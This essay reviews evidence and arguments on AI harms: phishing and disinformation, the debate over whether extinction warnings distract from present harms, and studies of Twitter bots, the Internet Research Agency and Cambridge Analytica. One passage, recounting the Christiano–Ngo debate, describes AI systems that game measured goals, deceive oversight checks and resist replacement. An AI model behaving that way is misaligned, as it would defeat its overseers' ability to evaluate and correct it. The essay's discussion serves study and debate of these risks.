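Their main example of misuse is phishing. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a friendly email to a company's accountant. The model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or theft, because the harm lies in what the criminal does with the reply. A model strict enough to refuse would also refuse honest marketers. The main defences therefore belong where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Engineers have improved these defences against human attackers for decades, and can now use AI to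 improve them further.

Disinformation fits this model less well than phishing does, because a false belief is harder to notice than a theft. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies arguably neglected safety and that regulators were slow to act, partly because harm from a feed is much harder to attribute than harm from a faulty vehicle. Their optimism is better founded for harms that victims can detect.

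They also expect AI to spread slowly. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. Institutions can also act after a shock, as regulators did by introducing new automatic trading halts after the 2010 flash crash.

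Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, however, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, but their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

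Software security offers some encouragement. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. But the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could upset the balance again, with schools and hospitals especially exposed.

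They would nevertheless rather build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict models. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay misuse only briefly. They also admit that governments have done too little to build resilience. Their argument shows that societies could adapt to misuse, but not that they will adapt in time.

### Replies

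*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions' approval.

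It also disputes a forecast by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted Ronald Reagan's charisma, so there is no reason to assume that the best human persuader yet observed marks the limit of persuasion. This is a fair objection to a fixed human limit, but it doesn't show how far a machine could exceed that limit. The audience may also limit persuasion. Simon and Altay think persuasion is hard because people ignore most messages and distrust unfamiliar sources, and more eloquence would not necessarily change either habit.

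The AI Futures Project borrows a joke about security from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but nothing protects you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spam filters work because most attackers have limited resources and can't rewrite society's rules. A hostile AI far more capable than people might have neither limitation. The group agrees that ordinary defences might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak, so much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become, which the history of bots and social media feeds cannot settle.

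Another reply is that small effects are hard to measure. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections, we’re still working* describes researchers who had to build their own archive of AI-made campaign material. They focused particularly on minor races, where others had suggested that AI might matter more. Simon and Altay acknowledge that independent researchers are losing access to platform data, but argue that a large effect would still have shown up, for example as a gap between polls and results. That is reasonable, but a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race and still be too small to distinguish from ordinary polling error. Simon and Altay themselves say that the evidence does not exclude subtle effects.

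Harm may also have been small because the warnings worked. Simon and Altay accept that alarm may have helped, and that overreacting could do less harm than underreacting in the long run. Part of the 2023 argument was that journalists and fact-checkers kept misinformation rare in rich democracies with strong news media, where most of its evidence came from. One way to check is to look at countries without such institutions. If AI did no more harm there, successful defence would be a less likely explanation for the limited harm.

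### Premises that could fail

The argument assumes that a message must first compete for attention, and this is the premise most exposed to change. It holds for posts and advertisements, but people go to a chatbot with a question and read the answer. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. Simon and Altay expected AI companies to refuse to let political actors target users through their systems. Company policy and the law, rather than scarce attention, would then protect people who rely on chatbots, and a company can change its policy quickly.

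The claim about demand would fail if researchers found that people with no prior interest in a falsehood commonly came to believe it and seek it out after exposure. The claim that crude fakes are good enough would fail if realistic ones proved far more persuasive with the same story and source. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about persuasion needs a more demanding test than most experiments provide. They object that participants in one prominent evaluation risked nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity. In a fair test, people would have to be asked to give up something they really wanted to keep, which limits what researchers can ethically try.

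## Two arguments that present and future dangers are separate questions

Russell treats the past harms of narrow AI as a warning about powerful AI, while Simon and Altay dispute how large those harms were. Other writers doubt that those harms have much bearing on powerful AI, for opposite reasons. Some critics of AI companies argue that present harms are real and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is speculation that helps the companies avoid blame. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence think it would be a new kind of actor, as dangerous even if social media feeds and bots had never hurt anyone.

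### Present harms and speculative ones

The economist Daron Acemoglu took the critics' side in a 2021 Washington Post article. According to MIT News, he argued that AI was already affecting the labour market, criminal justice and democratic politics, and that its use needed oversight. He told readers to fear AI as it already was and to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". He argued that superintelligence could be set aside because almost all progress had come on narrow tasks and AI could do nothing close to true reasoning.

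In his academic work, Acemoglu was less sure about the present harms. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) found no conclusive evidence that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but thought people should understand them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. People who worry about superintelligence give the same reason for acting early. Acemoglu could consistently accept that reason for job losses and reject it for superintelligence only by relying on his claim that AI was nowhere near reasoning.

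Acemoglu now has a much higher opinion of what AI can do. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a system that produces plausible text without understanding it. He praised its progress in coding and mathematical proof. His main worries are still about jobs and whether AI will help workers or replace them. That is a reasonable order of priorities, but the main premise of the 2021 argument for ignoring superintelligence no longer holds.

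Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". In a DAIR Institute (2023) statement, they criticised an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. They want the law to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what their products generate.

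Acemoglu thought superintelligence too remote to worry about. Gebru and her co-authors go further and think that talking about it is itself harmful, because it treats software as responsible for what happens. Someone who believes that "the AI" rejected her job application may not ask which company built the system or which manager decided to use it. Alex Hanna and Bender make a related charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They write that executives warned of extinction while making only toothless voluntary commitments, and that corporate labs misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender still made this argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

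AI companies do stand to gain from a frightening reputation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a story in the GPT-4 system card, a document OpenAI chose to publish about the model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the alarming behaviour. In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply that they are simply warning people about an inevitable future. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't refute the claim, but they are a reason to check it against outside evidence.

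Talk of future dangers does not always protect companies from accountability. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for concentrating on speculative systems, but one of its examples is a set of rules that would require developers of large models to share technical information with the US government and show that the models stay within safety limits. These rules would bind the same companies that Hanna and Bender want to hold to account, though they would do little for a tenant rejected by a biased screening program.

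The computer scientist Cal Newport suggests another way the idea of superintelligence could do harm now. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on negligence at OpenAI, and suspects that people there excused it because they believed they were working towards something far grander. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than a catastrophe.

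Hanna and Bender also rely on the claim that language models cannot reason, and compare them to Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random. That claim is hard to reconcile with the progress Acemoglu describes. Their argument about wages, discrimination and surveillance still holds, because a system does not have to reason well to harm people in these ways.

Bender (2026) objects instead, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If she is right, anyone who argues from the AI of 2016 to the AI of 2036 has to show that the two share more than a name. Russell can do this because his argument concerns systems trained on a flawed objective, whatever people call them, but a mere list of bad things that "AI" has done would not be enough.

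### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be partly tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third included only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

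Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings, compared with the control group.

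| Rating of immediate harms | When first measured | In the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for testing so many. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42, the study's best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. That experiment was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one of each type.

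In all groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

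The careful version is right because a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a regulator cannot assign the same inspector to two problems at once. Some participants also ranked outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their main conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

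The institutional version of the claim has also become more plausible since Acemoglu wrote. A subject can crowd out others only if it gets much attention, and in 2021 few politicians discussed superintelligence. By late 2023, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the risk of extinction from AI had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and the British government had held a summit on AI safety. Comparing how agencies divided their staff and budgets before and after 2023 would test the claim much better than another survey.

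### Powerful AI as a new kind of actor

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Acemoglu in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). His main objection is that a present harm is no evidence against a future one. He imagines someone who hears that climate change could cause mass famine by 2100, replies that it is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about the famine.

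In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander discusses an objection from a reader, Eugene Norman, that future climate change is the same process as today's, only further along, whereas narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence. The objection makes the analogy awkward for anyone who thinks the two dangers are separate, though it does not make Acemoglu's inference valid. Today's wildfires are good evidence of worse ones to come, so a strict parallel would make today's bots evidence about superintelligence, which is closer to Russell's position. Another of Alexander's comparisons, with share prices, fits better because a 0.5% fall yesterday neither predicts an economic collapse nor rules one out.

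Alexander also thought the evidence for present harm was thin. Acemoglu's article focused on jobs, but the study it relied on found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI work. It found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander considered this a poor basis for telling people to worry about the present instead of the future.

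He then compares AI with electricity. The Chinese government uses AI to watch the Uyghurs, which he thinks is terrible, but it presumably also uses electricity to run its cameras and fences. Electricity put lamplighters out of work, and radio and television carried propaganda. He argues that any general-purpose technology makes people more efficient, including those who want to do evil. People have always misused technology, he writes, but "technology misusing itself is a novel problem", because a superintelligence would itself be an actor and people would have only partial control over its ethics.

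The comparison shows that such harms are not unique to AI, but it doesn't show that they are small. Alexander allows that more oversight of electricity might have been a good idea. The comparison also leaves out side effects, such as those of the feed in Russell's argument, which is neither an evildoer's tool nor an independent actor. If such cases are common, they connect the two kinds of danger that Alexander separates.

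Gebru and her co-authors would reject the idea of AI as a new actor, because they think it excuses the builders. But builders could still be responsible for a system that acts against their wishes, just as a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone. Whether software can act this way is a factual question, and the answer does not determine who should be liable.

In his reply to readers, Alexander makes the gap between narrow and powerful AI look smaller. He agrees that a formula for deciding parole will never become superintelligent. But the program DeepMind built to master Go also learned to play chess at a world-beating level within a day. He expects learning systems to become gradually more general, until they can learn whole careers and pursue larger goals. Another reader asked how such steady progress could produce something completely new. Alexander answers that human brains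 are much like rat brains, only bigger, so an increase in scale can produce something different in kind.

This makes it harder to say where the precedent stops being useful. If the path is continuous, we should learn something about each stage from the one before it, even if we learn little about the final one. Alexander accepts this for research, since he thinks that learning how parole software reaches its decisions could help people find out whether a far more capable system is hiding its goals. His claim of separateness therefore applies to whether powerful AI would be dangerous, but not to the work of making AI safe.

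Abram Shulsky of the Hudson Institute reads the social media record in a similar way in Persuasion's *Will AI Kill Us All?*. He points out that social media's alleged harms had nothing to do with machines outsmarting anyone, but he thinks they offer hints about chatbots, if not superintelligence, because chatbot makers have similar financial incentives. A chatbot that always wants to talk about its user's interests and seldom disagrees might leave lonely people more isolated.

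Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold an extreme position on this side of the debate. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose what a superintelligent one would want. Yudkowsky had been making his case for almost two decades, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. On the book's website page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, the former White House official Fiona Hill states the conclusion that a super-empowered AI "will have no need for humanity". The argument does not depend on whether bots or feeds ever changed a vote, or on whether deepfakes are harmful. Evidence that developers can reliably control what their systems want would count against it.

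### The cost of a weak example

Alexander had already considered the opposite strategy in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020). He admired how normal Russell made the danger sound. Readers believed that AI was causing harm through deepfakes and feeds that radicalised people, so Russell only had to add that future AI would do the same and more. But Alexander thought the evidence for several of these harms was poor, and he imagined people in 2040 asking why they should believe scientists who had once panicked about deepfakes. A movement that joined every panic about AI might have no credibility left when it most needed to be believed.

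He immediately took back part of this worry, noting that society rarely punishes people for being wrong, but he still disliked being associated with claims that might not be accurate. He admitted that it sounds absurd for people who fear extinction by robots to find fears of fake videos too far-fetched, but thought it could be right. Evidence can rule out a modest claim about the present more firmly than an extreme one about the distant future. For example, runaway global warming in a hundred years is more likely than a temperature of 75°F in San Francisco tomorrow when the forecast is 59°F.

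Zack M. Davis, a reader of the review, replied that Alexander had missed the more important reason for honesty. Alexander was concerned with whether people would go on trusting the speaker, while Davis argued that listeners need accurate information to make up their own minds. They can properly weigh a speaker's arguments against everything else they know only if he reports the ones that really convinced him. If he picks the arguments most likely to win them over, they lose that ability, even if nobody ever finds out.

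On this principle, it matters how Russell came to his own view. Alexander wondered whether the book was a rhetorical feat or just a record of Russell's thinking. Another reader, who had talked with Russell, believed it was mostly a record, and said it was closer to their own reasons for taking AI risk seriously than the traditional futurist story was. If the book was mostly a record of his thinking, Russell was doing what Davis recommends. Sincerely chosen examples can still be wrong, though, and anyone convinced by a mistaken one should reconsider when they learn of the mistake.

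People who campaign about AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction therefore have an incentive to talk about something else, the temptation Davis warns against. Yudkowsky and Soares have resisted it and state their conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

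Deepfakes were Alexander's main example of an exaggerated harm. In 2020 he wrote that they had been available for a couple of years with no consequences worse than "a few teenagers using them to make pornography". He saw no reason a forged video should be worse than a forged photograph or memo. He thought that if someone faked a sex tape of a politician, everyone would just laugh.

Judging by Simon and Altay's review of the 2024 elections, his prediction about politics was fairly accurate. But his view of the harm as a whole has held up badly, because fraudsters have since used deepfakes, and Hanna and Bender list deepfake pornography among the existing dangers of AI.

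His mistake was to consider only whether viewers would be fooled. A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, though a politician may be able to laugh it off more easily than a schoolgirl can. His comparison with forged photographs also ignored how much skill a convincing forgery used to require. Dismissing a harm that turns out to be real can damage credibility too, so his argument is a reason to describe present harms accurately rather than play them down.

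### Can a system without goals cause a lasting catastrophe?

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, have debated a possibility between Alexander's two categories. Christiano described a future in which human reasoning gradually loses influence to AI systems that developers select by trial and error for meeting easily measured goals. For example, a police force might train a system to reduce reported crime and get fewer reports instead of less crime. If the same thing happened in companies and governments, society would change in ways nobody had chosen. Ngo, who calls this a slow-rolling catastrophe, doubted that narrow systems could cause it.

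He argued that the police system could not keep succeeding for long without sophisticated planning, because it would have to stop surveys from revealing the true level of crime and overcome the people who objected. A system capable of that would no longer be narrow, and the danger would be the familiar one of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. More general systems should also be easier to train on vague goals such as "make the city safer", which would reduce the incentive to use crude measures.

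Ngo also thought the pressure to hand over control was weak. Large technology companies have enough cash to give up some profit, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller disasters. An automated economy might be easier to understand than today's, because officials could track more of it.

Christiano replied that he had meant systems that understand the world in detail, not narrow ones, so this part of the disagreement was largely a misunderstanding. Ngo thought Facebook's news feed steered society, in a weak sense, towards polarisation. Christiano thought it did so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. If the feed causes polarisation, it does so as a by-product of being optimised for short-term reactions, and getting better at producing those reactions would not make it correspondingly better at polarising people. He was more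 concerned about a company that tested versions of its product on many users over long periods and kept whichever did best on some measure. Scaling that up would steer society towards whatever the company measured.

The distinction is important for Russell's forecast, since harm that is only a by-product need not grow as systems improve.

Their remaining disagreement was about what a system learns from its training. Christiano gave a simplified example in which developers train it on people's ratings after a week, check it against ratings after a year, and care about how things look after a century. A system whose goal is to help and a system whose goal is high ratings would both pass the first two tests, but could behave differently later. Ngo expected training to favour the first, because the system would see and respond to instructions throughout training but would be bad at fooling anyone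 for most of it. He also expected thousands of experts to spend years studying the most powerful systems, which would have had no practice at passing such checks by deception. Christiano thought developers would soon train systems to do well on these expensive checks too. He put the chance of a good result, if people really tried, between about 25% and 75%.

Ngo also asked why people could not simply replace a bad system later. Christiano answered that change might be too fast. Serious investment in the problem might start only five or ten years before AI transformed the economy, he said, and systems might eventually resist replacement. By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, and Christiano agreed that many details of his story were probably unrealistic.

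Present AI systems might contribute to a catastrophe without controlling anything. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that they could make dangers from other recognised sources more likely, and notes that they could also help people deal with those dangers. On this view, the effects of narrow AI matter to humanity's survival even if superintelligence is never built.

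Ngo himself thought narrow AI might be seriously dangerous in one area, manipulation. Developers can collect plenty of data on it because many people can give detailed feedback, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes slowly. A system would not need a broad understanding of the world to become very good at manipulating one person's emotions. He expected addictive AI to be at worst a large public health problem, since people learn to avoid addictive things, but he feared that AI propaganda could help a totalitarian government take power and keep it. That danger depends on how much such systems can change people's minds, so even on Ngo's view the record of bots and targeted advertising is relevant to the worst outcomes.

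## Did bots, troll farms and targeted advertising change minds before language models?

For years before ChatGPT, governments, companies and hired operators used software to try to change people's minds. Accounts of those years usually centre on Twitter bots, Russia's Internet Research Agency and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In all three cases, people did more of the work by hand than these accounts suggest. It is also much easier to show that they tried to change minds than that they succeeded.

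### Social bots

A typical bot was very simple. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) describes one that retweeted posts with the hashtag #GreenEnergy to about 1,000 followers. Such bots were fairly common in Twitter's early days, and spammers could reach a bot's followers just by adding its hashtag to an advertisement. Operators who wanted to influence opinion had many accounts repeat the same post so that it looked popular, as in the Cynk episode. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) found that simple bots tended to interact with more human-like bots, and that bots retweeted and mentioned different groups of users in different ways. A person had usually written the posts, and the software mostly selected which ones to repeat and when.

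Early estimates of bot numbers were high. Varol and colleagues classified nearly 14 million accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-speaking accounts were bots. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reviewed such research and put the share of accounts engaged in some kind of spam at 9% to 21%. Other researchers estimated that bots posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites, and 19% of tweets during the 2016 US presidential election.

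Many of these figures came from Botometer, a public tool originally called BotOrNot. According to *Social Bots* (2023), versions of it had been running for over seven years. Its makers trained it on accounts people had labelled "bot" or "human", using more than 1,000 features such as how often an account tweets and how many followers its contacts have. Botometer gives each account a score from 0 to 1, and researchers usually choose a threshold and count every account above it as a bot.

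Counting accounts in this way can give a badly wrong total even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose a detector flags 90% of bots and correctly clears 90% of people, and a researcher runs it on 100,000 accounts, of which 2% are bots. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bots and 9,800 of the 98,000 people. People own 84% of the flagged accounts, and the researcher reports almost six times as many bots as there are. The table shows how the result depends on the real share of bots.

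| Real share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of flagged accounts | Share of bots reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13,500 | 8,500 | 39% | 22% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 84% | 11.6% |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 10% |

On a network with no bots, this detector would still flag 10% of accounts as bots. A researcher who knew the exact error rates could correct for them, but those rates vary between groups of users. If the detector wrongly flagged 11% of people in the 2% example instead of the assumed 10%, the corrected estimate would be 3.2%.

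Botometer, a real tool, did worse than this imaginary one. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran it every day for three months on 4,134 accounts, including those of American and German politicians and self-declared bots. They then simulated a population with 15% bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76. Of the accounts the tool flagged, 41% belonged to people, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When all the people in the simulation were German politicians, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts. The 15% figure was also doubtful, because Varol and colleagues had obtained it with an earlier version of the same tool.

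Gallwitz and Kreil checked flagged accounts by hand. An earlier study had used the 0.76 threshold to estimate that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated that study in May 2019, Botometer flagged 270,572 accounts, or 51.8%. They inspected 109 of these, spread evenly through the list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. They also inspected 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. Of these, 116 showed no sign of automation, and their owners included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five, which included a feed of research job openings, were harmless.

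Gallwitz and Kreil go further and write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence does not justify that much doubt. They found no bots in a sample of 109 flagged accounts, but up to about 2.7% of all the flagged accounts, or some 7,300, could still be bots. They did not check accounts that the tool had cleared, and they looked at the German parties' followers 20 months after the election, when Twitter could already have removed some bots. Investigators have also found malicious fake accounts by other means. It is safer to conclude that nobody knows how many social bots there were. That uncertainty also weakens reassuring studies that used Botometer, such as one in *Science* that found people, not bots, responsible for the faster spread of false news.

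### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a troll farm, an office whose staff post under false identities. It was based in St Petersburg and had close links to the Russian government. According to Fortune (2018), US prosecutors said its staff worked day and night shifts that matched American time zones and were told to post about immigration, race, religion and police misconduct. One account, @TEN_GOP, posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained 100,000 followers.

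Automation played a supporting role. Staff built up fake Twitter accounts and used a network of bots to amplify them, according to BuzzFeed News's account of the report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference. Staff also sent private messages to real users. Paid advertising was a small part of the operation. The agency bought about 3,500 Facebook advertisements for roughly $100,000, according to LSU's *Russia and The Mueller Report*.

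Facebook estimated that 126 million people might have seen at least one of the agency's posts over two years. This is the best-known measure of the agency's reach, but it gives little indication of how much anyone saw.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured exposure more closely in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account these people followed and picked out those from the IRA.

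In the last month of the campaign, users' timelines contained an average of about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average is misleading because 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and most users had none in a typical week. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. Most of the posts appeared because ordinary users had retweeted them.

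Exposure did not predict any meaningful change in people's opinions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The estimated effect on voting was a 0.18 percentage point fall in support for Donald Trump, with a 90% interval from a 1.15 point fall to a 0.78 point rise.

By a rough calculation, the IRA's tweets alone are very unlikely to have decided the election. Suppose the true effect was at the top of the interval, so that 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap among Twitter users would change by 1.56 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If users voted at the same rate as everyone else and exposure was similar across states, the gap in the whole electorate would change by about 0.33 points, which is less than half of Trump's margin in Wisconsin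 (0.77 points) or Pennsylvania (0.72).

The study is less conclusive about opinions. Eady and colleagues could rule out an association larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures. But they cite a large field experiment in which professional issue advertisements moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations, so the Russian posts could have been many times as persuasive as those advertisements without the study detecting it.

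In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, in October and November 2017. They found no substantial effect of interacting with Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts on six measures, including dislike of the other party, political ideology and the accounts people followed. However, only 44 people in the main analysis had first interacted with IRA accounts between the surveys, compared with 1,106 who had never done so. A simple comparison of groups that size would usually miss an average difference below about 0.4 standard deviations, though the researchers' statistical adjustments may have made smaller differences detectable. In a longer analysis that included 213 people who had interacted with IRA accounts, they again found no substantial effect,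 but they measured only ideology. Twitter had also suspended many of the IRA accounts before the surveys began.

Both studies cover only Twitter, and neither could confirm that people had read the posts. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) criticise them for this and present the most serious contrary evidence. About 13,500 people installed software that recorded the advertisements on their screens in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Kim and colleagues identified Facebook advertisements that could discourage voting and compared participants' exposure to them with official turnout records. The sponsors had not disclosed their campaigns to the authorities, and the IRA was only one of them.

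After adjustment for 35 other characteristics, turnout was 65.89% among people who saw these advertisements and 67.75% among those who did not. The advertisements disproportionately reached non-white voters in battleground states. Among non-white voters in majority-non-white counties in those states, the estimated difference in turnout was 17.3 percentage points, although estimates for some smaller groups were imprecise.

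The result deserves attention because this study, unlike the two Twitter studies, used official turnout records, but it is fragile. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant when the comparison group included only people who saw other political advertisements, or only people who saw none. The study also counted promoting a third-party candidate as voter suppression. Kim and colleagues equate the average difference with 4.7 million lost votes, or about 1.9% of all American adults. This seems to assume that every adult saw such an advertisement, though many people in their own study did not. They urge caution about cause and effect because the advertisers targeted people rather than choosing them at random.

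### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a group of companies that sold data analysis and advertising to political campaigns. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success in exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities to sway them. Microtargeting means using personal data to tailor messages to small groups or individuals.

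Some of that data came from an app by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. The app offered a personality quiz, and about 300,000 Facebook users gave it access to their data. It also collected data about their friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimated the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan predicted people's personalities from the pages they had liked, and his company supplied SCL with data on about 30 million American voters.

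The UK's data protection regulator examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data (ICO, 2020). SCL had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The records investigators found were less complete, with about 3,000 points on 100 million people in one set and only ten psychological measures on 30 million in another. SCL mostly used well-known algorithms from free software libraries. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people who weren't in the data used to build them, and some of its own staff doubted the company's public claims.

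The ICO could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It also found no significant role for Cambridge Analytica in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Kogan had supplied data on American voters, and for the campaign group Leave.EU the company did only a limited analysis of a political party's membership list. Some of the confusion about the company's role may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian contractor that worked for both SCL and the official Vote Leave campaign. For Vote Leave, AggregateIQ used the campaign's own data and Facebook's standard tools.

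None of this excuses the company, because a firm can violate people's privacy without persuading anyone. The regulator found poor data practices and plans to move data abroad to avoid scrutiny. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix was banned for seven years from serving as a company director.

*Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes research by Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) on whether personality targeting works. They showed more than 3.5 million people Facebook advertisements for consumer products, tailored to predictions of whether users were extraverted or open to new experiences. Advertisements that matched the user's personality led to up to 50% more purchases.

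Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that this was not a properly randomised experiment. Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the users it expects to respond, so the people who saw the matching version may have differed from those who saw the mismatched one, and that difference could explain some or all of the extra sales. Even if matching did increase sales, it may not change how people vote. The experiment also doesn't show that Cambridge Analytica could predict personalities well enough to use the method.

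### Disinformation for hire

Other firms sold influence operations in secret. In July and August 2022, reporters posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad, and recorded sales calls with an Israeli group that called itself Team Jorge. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* identifies its leader as Tal Hanan, who denied any wrongdoing. In its sales pitch, the group claimed that it normally charged 15 million euros for a presidential campaign and had worked on 33 of them, 27 successfully. The reporters verified only some of the group's methods.

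Much of the social media work was automated. Software called AIMS gave fake profiles stolen photographs, email accounts and a history of trivial comments, and routed their traffic through home internet connections to avoid detection. Hanan's brother said one operator could have about 300 profiles. Reporters linked more than 1,700 Twitter accounts to 21 campaigns, and those links are better evidence of malicious fake accounts than any Botometer score.

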